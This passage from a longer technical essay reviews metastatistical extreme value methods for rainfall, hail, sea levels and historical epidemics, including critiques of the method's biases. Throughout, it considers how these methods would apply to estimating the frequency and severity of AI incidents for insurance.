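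The labels are still useful for forecasting. Climate models predict El Niño months ahead, as Miniussi points out, so someone who needs the flood risk for the coming winter can use the curve for the expected phase instead of the long-run mixture.

### Cyclone rain in six cities

Tropical cyclones differ more plainly from ordinary storms. In *Analyses Through the Metastatistical Extreme Value Distribution Identify Contributions of Tropical Cyclones*, Miniussi, Villarini and Marani (2020) studied long daily rainfall records from Charleston, Charlotte, Jacksonville, New Orleans, Houston and Coloso in Puerto Rico. Cyclone rain and other rain had significantly different distributions in all six urban areas.

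A day's rain counted as cyclone rain if a storm's track came within 500 km of the gauge that day, the day before or the day after. The analysis also tried 250 km. Track records before 1970, when satellite coverage began, miss some storms, so Miniussi ran the analysis with and without them and found consistent results. The formula combined the yearly method with SMEV:

$$\zeta(x)\approx\frac{1}{S}\sum_{j=1}^{S}F_{\text{other}}(x;\theta_j)^{n_j}\,F_{\text{cyc}}(x;\theta)^{m_j}.$$

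Non-cyclone rain has a separate Weibull curve for each year, fitted to that year's $n_j$ wet days. Cyclone rain has a single curve fitted to the whole calibration sample, because the $m_j$ cyclone events in one year are too few to fit a curve.

For daily rain, the results were mixed. Splitting reduced the error at Charleston by up to about 20%, and the advantage grew as the calibration sample lengthened from 10 to 30 years, because cyclones were steadiest there and each added decade brought more of them to fit. At Charlotte, splitting increased the error. Coloso looked promising because it has frequent cyclones, but the split was no better there at long return periods and worse at short ones. The key points of *Analyses Through the Metastatistical Extreme Value Distribution Identify Contributions of Tropical Cyclones* are too sweeping for daily totals in stating that the split version outperforms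 the single one. *Extreme Rainfall from Tropical Cyclones Described Through the Metastatistical Extreme Value Distribution*, a set of conference slides on the same work by Miniussi, Villarini and Marani (2020), reports that neither version was consistently better.

One reason is that the group for ordinary rain still contained some cyclone rain, which the split was supposed to remove. Rain on consecutive days of one cyclone is highly correlated, so Miniussi kept only the wettest day of each storm as a cyclone event and put the storm's other wet days in the ordinary group.

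Three-day totals largely avoid this, since most of a storm's rain then falls into one or two observations. A total counts as cyclone rain if a cyclone influenced any of its three days. With these totals, separating cyclone rain from other rain reduced the error at five of the six sites. The reduction was at most about 40% at Charleston, Jacksonville and New Orleans, and about 15% at Coloso. The physical processes and rain gauges hadn't changed, and the estimates improved because the unit of observation was closer to the duration of a storm. The equivalent mistake in a record of AI incidents would be to file the first report of a failure under one type and its later consequences under another.

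Houston was the exception. There the split made the three-day estimates worse, with an error up to about 80% larger than that of the single curve. Miniussi offers several explanations:

- Fewer cyclones pass near Houston than near the other cities on the coast, so the cyclone curve has little data behind it.
- In August 2017 Hurricane Harvey dropped more than 800 mm of rain on the city in three days, over twice the next highest total. A separate study put its return period at roughly 2,000 years.
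- Houston also gets very heavy rain from the thunderstorms that produce tornadoes. The analysis counted this as ordinary rain, although it may need a third category.

Harvey seems the most convincing of these explanations. One extreme value can dominate a curve fitted to a small group of cyclones, but it barely moves a curve fitted to hundreds of ordinary observations. The shortage of cyclones is harder to judge, because an earlier satellite study that Miniussi cites found that cyclones supply a similar share of total rain, about 9 to 10%, at Houston, New Orleans and Charleston. The evidence for tornadoes is weak. Some of the heaviest non-cyclone rain fell in months with tornado reports nearby, but those reports go back only to 2006 and give no exact days.

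### When separate curves are worth fitting

Correct labels can make an estimate worse. For a rare severity, the product formula gives a yearly exceedance probability of about $\sum_k n_k(1-F_k)$. Pooling all the events gives the same value, $n(1-\bar F)$, where $n$ is the total count and $\bar F$ is the average of the $F_k$ weighted by their counts. If an analyst could fit the pooled distribution exactly, the labels would add nothing to the long-run estimate. They help only when a simple curve, such as a two-parameter Weibull, cannot fit the mixture.

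Suppose a city has 98 ordinary wet days a year with mean rainfall of 10 mm, and two cyclone events with a mean of 50 mm, both exponentially distributed. The true 100-year rainfall is then about 265 mm, almost entirely because of the cyclones. A single Weibull curve fitted to all the events by probability-weighted moments, the method used at Padua, gives about 113 mm, an amount that would be exceeded about once every five years. The estimate is too low because the cyclones are only 2% of the events and hardly affect the fit. If the two kinds are fitted separately, ten years of data provide only 20 cyclone events, so the estimated level has a random error of about 31% by the standard large-sample formula. This is still much smaller than the pooled curve's error, an underestimate of about 57%.

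Suppose a river has 14 floods a year, half from a phase with a mean size of 10 units and half from a phase with a mean of 12. The true 100-year flood is about 81 units, and a single Weibull curve gives about 80. Fitting a separate curve to each phase would remove this 1% error, but it would also halve the data behind each curve, which raises the random error with ten years of data from about 13% to about 15%. The analyst therefore does better to ignore the phases, even though they differ. Something similar probably happened at many of the gauges that showed an El Niño signal.

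Separate curves are therefore worthwhile when the regimes differ in their tails by more than the sampling error that the split adds. Each regime also needs enough correctly sorted events and a parent distribution that fits them. Poor fit may have been the problem at Coloso, where Miniussi found that the Weibull underestimated the heaviest daily rain. *A Unified Framework for Extreme Sub-daily Precipitation Frequency Analyses*, a later study of shorter rainfalls, addresses the same problem by using SMEV for extremes that come from the tail of the ordinary events instead of their entire distribution.

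For AI incidents, the tightest limit is likely to be the number of events. If there were two agent failures a year, five years of records would contain ten events. Even if their severities had as light a tail as the invented cyclones, the estimate of the 100-year level would have a random error of about 44%. Treating agent failures and chatbot complaints as one population could still produce a larger error.

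### Letting the parameters vary with conditions

Some differences have no sharp boundary. Hail in the Alps depends on the season, location and atmospheric conditions, and any division into types would be arbitrary. An analyst can instead let the parameters of the parent distribution vary continuously with measured conditions, called covariates.

Ehrensperger, Meyer and colleagues (2025), in *From Radar to Risk*, did this for hail in Austria. They built on a version of MEV that Falkensteiner and colleagues had developed for rain, in which every day has its own parameters:

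$$\zeta(x)\approx\frac{1}{S}\sum_{j=1}^{S}\prod_{d\in A_j}F(x;\theta_{jd}).$$

$A_j$ is the set of hail days in year $j$ at a given place, and $F$ is again a Weibull distribution. This is the extreme case of the product formula, in which each day is its own regime. A separate fit for a single day is impossible, so a neural network estimates the two Weibull parameters from the date, the location and weather data, including temperature, humidity, wind, lightning strength and the energy available to drive updraughts.

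With this approach, estimates for places with little hail can also use data from places with similar conditions. This helps because local hail records are extremely sparse. Ehrensperger and colleagues mention a network of hail-measuring pads in south-western France, where each pad recorded an average of about six hailfalls in 23 years. For Austria, they combined radar data from 2009 to 2022 with 3,943 checked reports of hail size, and mapped return levels for periods of up to 30 years on a one-kilometre grid.

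The map's accuracy is still unknown. Fourteen years of data are too few to check a 30-year level, and Ehrensperger and colleagues found no classical method that could serve as a benchmark at individual grid points. Their uncertainty band comes from training 50 networks and measuring how much the results differ. All 50 used the same 14 years of data, so the band does not account for the chance that those years were unusual.

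The training also weighted hailstones in proportion to their size percentile in the data, which keeps the many tiny ones from dominating the fit. However, this pulls the fitted curve towards the distribution of the larger of two hailstones drawn at random, so moderately rare sizes probably appear too frequent. The radar has the opposite bias for the largest hail, because its signal saturates and it severely underestimates stones above about 5 cm. Reports from the public correct some of this, though they come mostly from populated areas. The saturation is tolerable for the official hazard map, which puts everything above 5 cm into one class, but not for an insurer who needs to distinguish a severe loss from a ruinous one.

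### Inferring the groups from the maxima

When an analyst has neither labels nor useful covariates, the data themselves may reveal the groups. Carcaiso, de Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Mixture Models for Heterogeneous Extremes*, assume that each block belongs to one hidden group and that the maxima of group $k$ follow their own GEV distribution $G_k$. The maximum of a randomly chosen block then has the distribution

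$$\sum_k \pi_k\,G_k(x),$$

where $\pi_k$ is the probability of group $k$. This has the same form as the formula for regimes that take turns from year to year, with a GEV in place of $F_k^{n_k}$. The number of groups is unknown, so Carcaiso and colleagues use a Dirichlet process, a prior distribution that allows any number of groups and lets the data determine how many are occupied.

In tests on simulated sets of 1,000 maxima, the model recovered the true curve well whether the maxima came from one GEV distribution or two, though with two it tended to overestimate slightly. In a harder test with three overlapping groups that did not follow GEV distributions, it sometimes found the wrong number of groups but still estimated the upper part of the distribution reasonably well.

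The examples with real data used seasons as blocks. From 619 seasonal rainfall maxima at Lisbon, the model found two groups in 99.6% of its sampling steps, one mostly summers and the other mostly the rest of the year. It also found two groups in 532 seasonal temperature maxima from Hong Kong, with winter clearly separate. These results show that the model can rediscover a real division. They are weaker evidence that it can find one nobody suspected, since these labels could have been read from a calendar.

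The model also requires a lot of data. It uses only the maxima, so it discards the ordinary events that give MEV its advantage on short records. Each block must be long enough for the GEV to apply and short enough to belong to a single group, which is why Carcaiso and colleagues chose seasons over whole years. Five years of AI incidents contain 20 quarterly maxima, compared with more than 500 in each of their examples. Each quarter would also include incidents from chatbots, vehicles and autonomous agents, so no quarter would belong to a single group. For such a record, it is more practical to label each incident when it is recorded and use the product formula.

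## Epidemics since 1600: the method applied outside weather

A record of harm to people contains only the events that someone noticed and wrote down, whereas a rain gauge records every wet day. The closest precedent for applying MEV to records of harm is *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (Marani, Katul and colleagues, 2021), a study led by one of the method's inventors. It originally estimated that a pandemic as intense as the influenza of 1918–1920 should be expected once in 400 years. The journal published *Correction for Marani et al., Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* in March 2023, and the corrected article gives about 880 years.

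### From histories to a list of events

The team searched histories of disease and found 476 epidemics since 1600. To estimate severity, they used the 395 that occurred up to 1945. Of these, 182 have a known duration and death toll. Another 108 are known only to have killed fewer than 10,000 people, and 105 have dates but no death toll.

They measured severity by intensity, the yearly deaths as a share of world population:

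$$i=\frac{s}{d\,S_0},$$

where $s$ is the number of deaths, $d$ the duration in years and $S_0$ the world population when the epidemic began. The 1918 influenza killed about 32 million people over three years, by the estimate the team used, in a world of roughly 1.87 billion. Its intensity was therefore 5.7 deaths per thousand people per year. Marani and colleagues chose a yearly rate because it determines how well health systems cope. Dividing by population also makes the centuries comparable, since the world has about fourteen times as many people as in 1600. An epidemic of the same intensity today would kill about 45 million people a year. AI losses in dollars have no equally obvious denominator.

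The team counted two epidemics of the same disease as separate events only if they did not overlap in time, wherever they occurred, and neither began in the year the other ended. They merged records that broke this rule, including several outbreaks of plague in Europe in the 17th and 18th centuries. Applying the rule requires no evidence about who infected whom, which historians rarely have, but it can join unrelated outbreaks on different continents. With "same model" in place of "same disease", the rule would merge nearly all of an AI incident record, because people use popular models constantly and the failures never stop for a year.

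The team left out epidemics that were still active, such as HIV/AIDS, malaria and COVID-19. They also left out those that vaccines or effective treatments had ended, because they wanted the severities to reflect only the pathogen and how it spreads. It is hard to establish how each modern epidemic ended worldwide, so they dropped all epidemics after 1945 from the severity analysis but still counted them towards frequency.

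### One severity curve and a changing frequency

All diseases and all centuries share one parent distribution, a GPD. The probability that an epidemic reaches intensity $i$, for $i$ above $\mu$, is

$$H(i)=0.38\left(1+\xi\,\frac{i-\mu}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi},$$

with $\xi=1.40$, and with $\sigma=0.0113$ and $\mu=0.001$ deaths per thousand per year. The factor 0.38 appears because the team placed 244 of the 395 epidemics, or 62%, below $\mu$. Far out in this tail, an epidemic ten times as intense is only about five times rarer.

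For the 1918 intensity the formula gives

$$H(5.7)=0.38\times 707^{-0.714}\approx 0.0035,$$

or about one epidemic in 285. Among 395 epidemics, the expected number at least this intense is 1.4. The record contains one, the 1918 influenza itself, so the curve agrees with the data at the extreme, as far as a single event can show.

The largest number of epidemics in any year is 12, and the yearly rate changes about ninefold over the record. Marani and colleagues therefore divided the record into 20-year windows and took the MEV average over the years in each, using the same severity curve throughout. Windows of 10 to 30 years gave consistent results. As at Padua, variation in the count alone hardly matters for a rare event, so the return period is very nearly $1/[\bar n H(i)]$, where $\bar n$ is the window's mean number of epidemics per year. This is the ordinary threshold method with a rate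 that changes over time. It lets Marani and colleagues estimate severity from three and a half centuries of data and frequency from the last two decades.

*Calculating the Costs and Benefits of Advance Preparations for Future Pandemics* (Glennerster, Snyder and Tan, 2023) uses the yearly epidemic counts for 2000–2019 from the corrected study's supplement. Thirteen of those years had no epidemic and seven had one, so the yearly probability of exceeding $i$ simplifies to exactly $\frac{7}{20}H(i)$. For a 1918-like event, this gives a return period of about 820 years, close to the published figure.

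### What the correction changed

The table compares the return periods in the original article with those in the corrected version by Marani and colleagues. The ranges are 95% intervals.

| Event and conditions | Original, years | Corrected, years |
|---|---|---|
| 1918-like, at the frequency of 2000–2019 | 400 (332–489) | 877 (730–1,081) |
| 1918-like, at the frequency around 1918 | 91 (85–101) | 181 (151–223) |
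| 1918-like, if today's frequency triples | 127 (115–141) | 292 (243–360) |
| As intense as COVID-19 by mid-2021 (0.33) | 59 (55–64) | 129 (120–140) |
| COVID-19 without interventions (2.63) | 209 (182–244) | 523 (450–622) |

None of the intervals in the two columns overlap, although both columns use the same severity curve. With a chance of 0.0035 per epidemic, the original figures of 400 and 91 years imply about 0.7 and 3.1 epidemics a year. The corrected figures imply about 0.33 and 1.6. In the notes to its data, *A Global Epidemics Dataset (1500-2020)* (2021), the team attributes the revision to an error in its code. Glennerster, Snyder and Tan (2022), an earlier version of the vaccine study, took twelve epidemics for 2000–2019 from the original supplement, while the later version has seven. When events are this infrequent, adding or removing a few changes the estimate substantially.

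The last row allows for lockdowns and other measures by assuming that an unchecked COVID-19 would have killed eight times as many people. In the corrected text, the chance of such an event during a 100-year life is 17%, though the summary at the front of the article still has the original 38%. The corrected chance rises to 44% if new diseases emerge three times as often. The corrected return period implies a chance of about 54% for an event as deadly as COVID-19 had actually been by mid-2021.

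Based on studies of diseases that cross from animals to people, the team projects that environmental change could triple how often epidemics occur over the coming decades. Because the severity curve stays fixed, this would cut the return period to about a third.

A stationary GEV fit gives a return period of 235 years for a 1918-like event at any date. Nearly all of the difference from 877 years comes from assuming a constant frequency. The full record averages about 1.14 epidemics a year, and multiplying that by 0.0035 gives an annual probability of about 0.004, or a return period of 250 years, without fitting a GEV. The GEV's probability is slightly too low for the years around 1918, but for today it is nearly four times the corrected MEV estimate, although Marani and colleagues describe it as misleadingly low.

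### Whether severity stays the same

A single severity distribution is plausible because one curve fits epidemics of many diseases over almost four orders of magnitude, and because the estimates of $\sigma$ and $\xi$ barely change for any $\mu$ between 0.0005 and 0.02. Without assuming a single distribution, we could learn almost nothing about rare large epidemics from 20 years of data, since most epidemics in any window are small.

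A good fit to the pooled record, however, is weak evidence that the curve was the same in every period. If $\sigma$ had been ten times larger in one half of the record than in the other, with the same $\xi$, the pooled data would still have a power-law tail with the same exponent, and we probably could not detect the mixture from the 151 epidemics above $\mu$. But a severe outcome would have been about five times as likely per epidemic in the half with the larger $\sigma$. Fitting the halves separately would be a better test, though still a weak one. With about 75 epidemics in each half, the standard error of $\xi$ is roughly 0.28, so only a difference of about 0.8 or more could be distinguished from sampling noise.

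The assumption is weakest in the present-day estimate, which combines the frequency of epidemics in 2000–2019 with severities from before 1945. Antibiotics, intensive care and rapid vaccine development have changed how many people an outbreak kills. Marani and colleagues can defend the combination because their question concerns novel diseases, for which no treatment exists at first. But the recent frequency already reflects modern medicine, because doctors now contain some outbreaks before they become epidemics. Glennerster and colleagues attribute the low recent rate partly to antibiotics and better hospitals. If medicine also reduces the deaths in each epidemic, the 877-year estimate is too short as a forecast of actual deaths. Faster travel could have the opposite effect, and a deliberately engineered pathogen would come from a process with no past record.

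For AI, the same assumption would mean that new models and wider use change how many incidents occur but not how severe they are. This seems less plausible than it is for epidemics. A chatbot that invents a refund policy can cost a company one refund, while an agent with access to the company's payment system can empty an account through the same kind of mistake. Adding such permissions changes the severity distribution, so the analysis needs separate regimes like those that worked for cyclone rain. A fixed severity distribution could still be reasonable within a narrow class of use, such as customer-service chatbots that cannot take actions, if the analyst has enough incidents to check it.

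### Missing epidemics and uncertain tolls

To allow for errors in old death tolls, the team multiplied each observed intensity by a random factor between 0.5 and 1.5, refitted the curve, and repeated this 10,000 times. The intervals in the table come from these refits, which show that independent errors of this size have little effect on the fitted curve, since overestimates and underestimates largely cancel across the record.

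Ordinary sampling error is larger. Even if every death toll were exact, the standard large-sample formula would put the 95% range for the yearly probability of a 1918-like event at a factor of about 2.7 in either direction, because only 151 epidemics lie above $\mu$. The frequency is also uncertain because it is estimated from seven epidemics. Together, these uncertainties give a range of roughly 250 to 3,000 years for the present-day return period, compared with the published 730 to 1,081. For an AI record with 50 scored incidents and the same tail, uncertainty in the severity curve alone would widen the 95% range to a factor of nearly six in either direction.

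Some of the tolls are also uncertain by more than 50%. Marani and colleagues mention estimates of 20 to 100 million deaths for the 1918 influenza. The upper figure, which Glennerster and colleagues use, gives an intensity of 17.8, three times the value Marani and colleagues use. On the same curve, an event that intense has a return period of about 2,000 years.

A more basic limit of the perturbation test is that it changes the sizes of recorded epidemics but never adds missing ones. Marani and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring and reporting have changed, but argue that the changes mostly affect the early centuries and leave the recent estimates unaffected. That is reasonable for the recent counts, but the severity curve comes entirely from the older record, so any reporting bias in that record carries over into the estimate for today.

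Suppose that before 1945 historians recorded every severe epidemic but only half of the small ones. The recorded frequency would then be half the true one, and the share of severe epidemics would be twice the true share. These errors cancel when estimating the return period for the historical period. An estimate for the present, however, would combine a complete count with the same doubled share, giving a return period of 877 years when the true one was about 1,750. An analyst who takes severities from one reporting system and frequencies from another therefore needs to know the probability of reporting at each severity in both. This applies even more to AI records, where press attention often determines which incidents are included.

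Gaps in the recorded tolls can instead make the estimated probability too low. The team treated all 105 epidemics without a toll as lying below $\mu$, based on historical accounts. If these epidemics had exceeded $\mu$ as often as the 290 with recorded tolls, the probability of a severe epidemic would be 37% higher and the return period about 640 years. Documentation has improved, since only 9 of the 81 epidemics after 1945 lack a toll.

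### A tail without a finite average

When $\xi$ is 1 or more, the GPD has no finite mean. The average intensity equals the area under $H(i)$, and for large $i$ this curve falls only as $i^{-0.71}$, which is too slow for the area to be finite. Any finite record still has an average, but it jumps upward whenever a new largest event is added. In a very long record with this tail, the total would on average be only about 3.5 times the largest single event.

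Return levels still exist because they depend on the probability of exceeding a level, not on an average. With the corrected frequency, they rise about 25-fold, from about 0.27 deaths per thousand per year for the 100-year level to about 6.8 for the 1,000-year level. The estimate of $\xi$ has a standard error of about 0.2, so the data only just exclude a value of 1. A value slightly below 1 would hardly be better in practice, since the average would be finite but very hard to estimate.

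Deaths in a year can't exceed the population, so the true average intensity must be finite, but the data do not determine it. Glennerster and colleagues needed an average to decide whether governments should pay for vaccine factories in advance, so they had to choose a maximum intensity. They used 5.7 in the 2022 version of their paper and 17.8 in the 2023 version. If every epidemic above the maximum is counted as being at the maximum, the fitted curve gives an average intensity per epidemic of 0.059 with a maximum of 5.7, 0.086 with 17.8, and 0.30 with a maximum set at human extinction.

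The choice of limit also affects the policy result. With the 17.8 limit, building capacity in advance is worth $504 billion more than waiting for a pandemic to start. Halving the limit reduces this to $402 billion, and removing it, so that only extinction bounds the curve, raises it to $1,255 billion. The investment is worthwhile in all three cases, but without the limit, most of its value comes from pandemics worse than any in the record.

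How far to trust the curve beyond the data is a matter of judgment. In an April 2021 conference abstract, before the correction, Marani and colleagues estimated that a pandemic killing most of the world's population would recur in less than 12,000 years on average. At the corrected frequency, the same curve gives an average of roughly 20,000 years between epidemics that kill half the population within a year, nearly 90 times the intensity of the worst epidemic in the data. A power law that bends downward above the 1918 level might fit the record about as well and make such an event far rarer.

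An alternative is to simulate how diseases spread. *Estimated Future Mortality from Pathogens of Epidemic and Pandemic Potential* does this and arrives at an average of 2.5 million deaths a year from respiratory pandemics. This average is finite, but it too depends on what the modellers assume about the worst outbreaks.

Insurance policies usually limit how much the insurer pays. If AI losses had a tail this heavy, the average loss would be infinite and an unlimited policy would have no fair price. A limit keeps the expected payment finite, so an insurer could still price a capped policy. The price would depend heavily on the limit, because each tenfold increase in the limit would roughly double the expected payment.

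## Sea levels and Alpine cloudbursts: where the method fails and how it has been repaired

Most of the evidence in MEV's favour comes from the group that developed it. Serinaldi and colleagues are outside that group, although they had earlier published a similar model, and they now criticize both. They argue that deriving the distribution of yearly maxima is unnecessary, because the parent distribution already contains the information needed to estimate return levels. They also find that fitting each year separately makes return levels too high. An analyst who skips the yearly maxima but still averages separate yearly fits will get the same overestimate.

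### Reading the return level from the parent distribution

An analyst cannot calculate MEV without first fitting a parent distribution $F$ to the ordinary events. At that point the return period of a severity $x$ is already available as

$$T=\frac{\mu}{1-F(x)},$$

where $\mu$ is the average time between ordinary events, in years. With 100 events a year, $\mu$ is 0.01, so the 100-year level is the severity that one event in 10,000 exceeds. For the drier of the two invented Padua climates ($C=7.3$ mm, $w=0.82$), this gives 109.5 mm. Raising $F$ to the power of 100 and solving for the yearly maximum gives 109.4 mm.

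The two calculations differ only for common events. At a return period of two years, the parent distribution gives 56 mm and the yearly maximum gives 52 mm, because the first is based on the number of events and the second on the number of years with at least one event. If the years differ, the analyst averages the parent distributions instead of the distributions of the maxima. This average must weight each year by its number of events, or it loses the link between busy years and severe ones, which the MEV average keeps.

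Serinaldi and colleagues illustrate the argument with two long tide-gauge records, 100 usable years from Newlyn in Cornwall and 120 from Hornbæk in Denmark. Caruso and Marani had applied MEV to both in 2022. Serinaldi and colleagues subtract each year's mean sea level, leaving the tides and storm surges, and keep daily maxima at least 30 days apart. They then fit a GPD to each year's peaks above a threshold that excludes about 13% of them. At both gauges, the MEV curve and the averaged parent distribution coincide at high levels. They conclude that MEV fits these records well because it averages over different years, and that modelling the maxima contributes nothing.

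Francesco Marra, who led the work that introduced SMEV, reviewed the article for the journal. In *Review of hess-2023-234*, he calls the redundancy argument "technically true" but considers a distribution of maxima useful because it can be compared with GEV estimates and with records that contain only yearly maxima, and because engineers already use results in that form. Serinaldi, Lombardo and Kilsby answer in *Reply on RC2* that the parent distribution is no harder to use than a GPD fitted above a threshold, which is also familiar to engineers.

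The redundancy argument seems correct, but it hardly affects the estimates, because for rare events both routes lead to the same return level and the same error. The choice matters more to an insurer whose policy covers moderately severe events. The insurer needs the expected number of events, which comes from the parent distribution, if the policy pays for every event, but if it pays at most once a year, the insurer needs the probability of at least one event, which comes from the yearly maximum.

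### When sampling noise looks like variety

The invented Padua climates already showed that averaging over imprecise yearly fits makes rare events look too frequent. Serinaldi and colleagues measured this effect with simulated records of 3 to 50 years, 1,000 for each setting. They drew the events from a Weibull distribution that stayed the same from year to year, so any difference between the yearly fits was sampling error.

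With a Weibull shape of 0.8, 50 years of data and an average of 50 or 100 events a year, the median MEV estimate of the 100-year level was about 1.25 times the true value. A level that high has a true return period of roughly 500 to 600 years. The GEV and GPD estimates scattered more widely, but their medians were about right.

The bias was smallest in the shortest records and grew as years were added. Marra, Nikolopoulos and colleagues had found the same pattern in a 2018 study of hourly rain and attributed it to the difficulty of estimating a tail from few events. Serinaldi and colleagues point out that this can't be the whole explanation, since three-year records have the fewest events but the smallest bias.

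The rest of the explanation is that the yearly fits' overestimates are much larger than their underestimates, so the errors don't cancel when averaged. Suppose every year has 100 events from the Weibull distribution with $w=0.82$, and consider the severity that has a true 1% chance of being exceeded in a year. By the standard large-sample formula, a yearly fit whose tail is one standard error too heavy puts this probability at about 4%, while a fit whose tail is one standard error too light puts it at about 0.2%. The average over all possible fits is about 2.3%, which makes a 100-year event look like a 43-year event.

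A minority of the fits causes most of this increase. About one yearly fit in 15 gives a probability of 8% or more. About 81% of three-year records contain no such fit, so a typical three-year estimate is not far from the truth. About 97% of 50-year records contain at least one, and the average settles near 2.3%. Adding years therefore reduces the scatter but moves the estimate closer to that wrong value. More events per year would help by making each fit more precise.

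This is compatible with Miniussi's finding that MEV has about half the GEV's error on real rain at long return periods. Those tests used short calibration samples, for which the GEV's scatter is larger than MEV's bias. With 50 years of data, the GEV's scatter shrinks but MEV's bias from yearly fits does not. MEV is therefore most useful for short records with many events in each year. The tide gauges have century-long records but at most about a dozen events a year, because peaks are kept 30 days apart.

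### Separating noise from real differences

The simplest repair is to fit one curve to all the years together, as SMEV does. In the example above, pooling 50 years gives 5,000 events, and the average fitted probability falls from 2.3% to about 1.02%, close to the true 1%. Adding years now improves the estimate. *Benefits of the simplified MEV for analyzing hourly precipitation extremes* cites earlier findings that SMEV estimates can be much less uncertain than GEV estimates when records are short. But pooling removes real differences between years, which put SMEV at a disadvantage in Miniussi's tests.

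Zorzetto, Canale and Marani (2020), in *Bayesian non-asymptotic extreme value models for environmental data*, offer an intermediate solution. Their hierarchical model treats the parameters of each year as unknown draws from a common distribution and estimates that distribution from all the years at once:

$$n_j\sim p(n;\lambda),\qquad \theta_j\sim g(\theta;\eta),\qquad x_{ij}\sim F(x;\theta_j).$$

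Here $x_{ij}$ is the size of event $i$ in year $j$, $\lambda$ governs how many events occur, and $\eta$ describes how much the years truly differ. The model for daily rain uses a binomial distribution for the number of wet days, a Weibull distribution for the amounts, and Gumbel distributions for the Weibull's yearly scale and shape. The estimated probability for next year's maximum is an average over the values of $\lambda$ and $\eta$ that are plausible given the data.

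The benefit is clearest at Mesa, Arizona, where the yearly shape estimates had a standard deviation of 0.16 and sampling error alone would produce 0.13 to 0.16. Since the variances of sampling error and true variation add, the true variation between years has a standard deviation of at most about 0.09. Plain MEV averages over the full 0.16. A hierarchical model would attribute most of the spread to sampling error and move each year's shape at least two-thirds of the way towards the common mean. Under this model, a longer record improves the estimate of $\eta$, which it cannot do under yearly averaging.

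A Bayesian model also needs prior distributions, which describe what values are plausible before the analyst sees the data. For rain, Zorzetto and colleagues can base these on the physical argument for a Weibull shape near 2/3. Nobody has a comparable argument for the severity of AI incidents, so a prior would have to come from judgment or other records.

In simulations and on 479 long daily rainfall records from the United States, the model compared well with Bayesian versions of the classical methods. It reduced uncertainty most in small samples and was less prone to overfitting. Unlike the original yearly average, however, it draws the number of events independently of the year's scale and shape, so it does not account for any tendency for years with many events to have severe ones as well.

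### What declustering does to the estimate

Both the yearly average and its repairs assume independent events, so analysts first decluster records of sea levels and river flows. Serinaldi and colleagues tested this practice on simulated daily values with a correlation of 0.3, 0.6 or 0.9 between one day and the next. For each series, they found the lag at which the correlation became negligible and kept only peaks separated by at least that lag.

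| Correlation between successive days | Minimum gap in days | Events left per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2–3 | 120–180 |
| 0.6 | 4–6 | 60–90 |
| 0.9 | 15–30 | 12–24 |

As the correlation rose, MEV's bias increased sharply and its scatter became as large as that of the classical methods. Fewer events per year make each yearly fit noisier, which strengthens the effect described above. Declustering also changes the sample, because the selected peaks are larger than typical daily values and no longer follow the distribution that generated the data. An alternative that Serinaldi and colleagues had developed earlier keeps every daily value and models the correlation directly. It was still biased, but less than MEV on the declustered data.

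The GEV and GPD estimates hardly changed. This is partly because the correlation between neighbouring days in the simulated series fades at the highest levels, so the largest values occur almost independently. Real storm surges can keep the sea high for several days, and a test with that kind of persistence would be harder for the classical methods. Marra accepts that serial correlation matters but objects to generalising, because its importance depends on the variable. He adds that correlation slows the convergence on which the GEV relies.

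For the tide gauges, Caruso and Marani chose a 30-day gap because it gave MEV its smallest estimation error. Serinaldi and colleagues object that the gap should depend on how long storms last, and that its only purpose is to make the events independent. Tuning the gap to the method under test biases the comparison in that method's favour. The same objection would apply to merging AI incidents in whichever way produced the smoothest curve.

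### Which averages the 2015 simulations compared

These results contradict the simulations in Marani and Ignaccolo's 2015 article introducing MEV, where MEV was nearly unbiased and the GEV was not. Serinaldi and colleagues attribute the difference to how that article combined its 1,000 simulated series.

One way to combine many fitted curves is to average their probabilities at a fixed severity, and the other is to average their severities at a fixed probability. Suppose one fit puts the 100-year rainfall at 92 mm and another puts it at 184 mm, both with exponential tails and 100 events a year. Averaging the two levels gives 138 mm, while averaging the probabilities gives about 170 mm because the heavier-tailed fit supplies nearly all the probability of an extreme.

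According to Serinaldi and colleagues, the 2015 figures averaged probabilities for the GEV and levels for MEV. This made the GEV look too high. It also removed MEV's bias from the figures, because the levels appear to have been averaged across the years within each series too. When they plotted the median GEV and averaged MEV's probabilities, as its definition requires, the GEV was accurate and MEV was too high.

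The reconstruction is plausible but has gaps. To match one of the published figures, Serinaldi, Lombardo and Kilsby had to use a Weibull shape of 0.73 instead of the stated 0.82, and two of the five original experiments were not described in enough detail to repeat. Their corrected figure also compares unlike quantities, a median for the GEV and a mean for MEV. An anonymous referee, quoted in their *Reply on RC1*, asked why they chose the median over the mean. They replied that the median of many GEV curves keeps the GEV's shape, unlike the mean. The referee judged the criticism of the 2015 comparison correct but the paper poorly written.

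The factor of 1.25 is stronger evidence because it comes from the separate experiment that used medians to summarize both methods. But the simulations in the 2012 preprint also used medians, and MEV was accurate in them. The averaging error in the 2015 figures would not account for that result, so some of the disagreement remains unexplained.

Marra accepts that the two kinds of average differ, but finds the criticism of the 2015 simulations unclear. He argues that if it concerns only how the simulated series were averaged, it applies to one article and not necessarily to MEV in general. This is true of the plotting error, but the bias from noisy yearly fits would affect any application that fits each year separately with too few events.

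### Whether ordinary rain predicts extreme rain

Sampling noise makes the estimated tail too heavy, but a wrong parent distribution can make it too light. Schmith and colleagues repeated the 2015 simulations, adding a tiny fraction of events from a second Weibull distribution with a longer tail to represent a physical process that produces extremes but few ordinary events. MEV, still fitted with a single Weibull for each year, gave biased estimates, with errors larger than its confidence intervals allowed. The GEV estimates were unbiased, and their errors were within the range allowed by their confidence intervals.

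Goodness-of-fit tests could not tell the two kinds of record apart. An invented case similar to the cyclone example shows why. Suppose a city has 99.5 ordinary wet days a year with a mean of 10 mm and one storm every two years with a mean of 50 mm, both exponentially distributed. The true 100-year rainfall is about 195 mm, but a single Weibull fitted to the mixture gives about 97 mm. The storms are 0.5% of the events, so they can move the cumulative distribution by at most 0.005. Fifty years of data would contain about 5,000 events, and with that many, a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test detects only gaps larger than about 0.01 to 0.02. The fitted Weibull could therefore pass the test and still underestimate the 100-year level by half.

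Schmith and colleagues advise strongly against using MEV on real data. Their full article, *A critical evaluation of the metastatistical approach to extremes* (2026), focuses on bias, uncertainty bands and goodness-of-fit tests.

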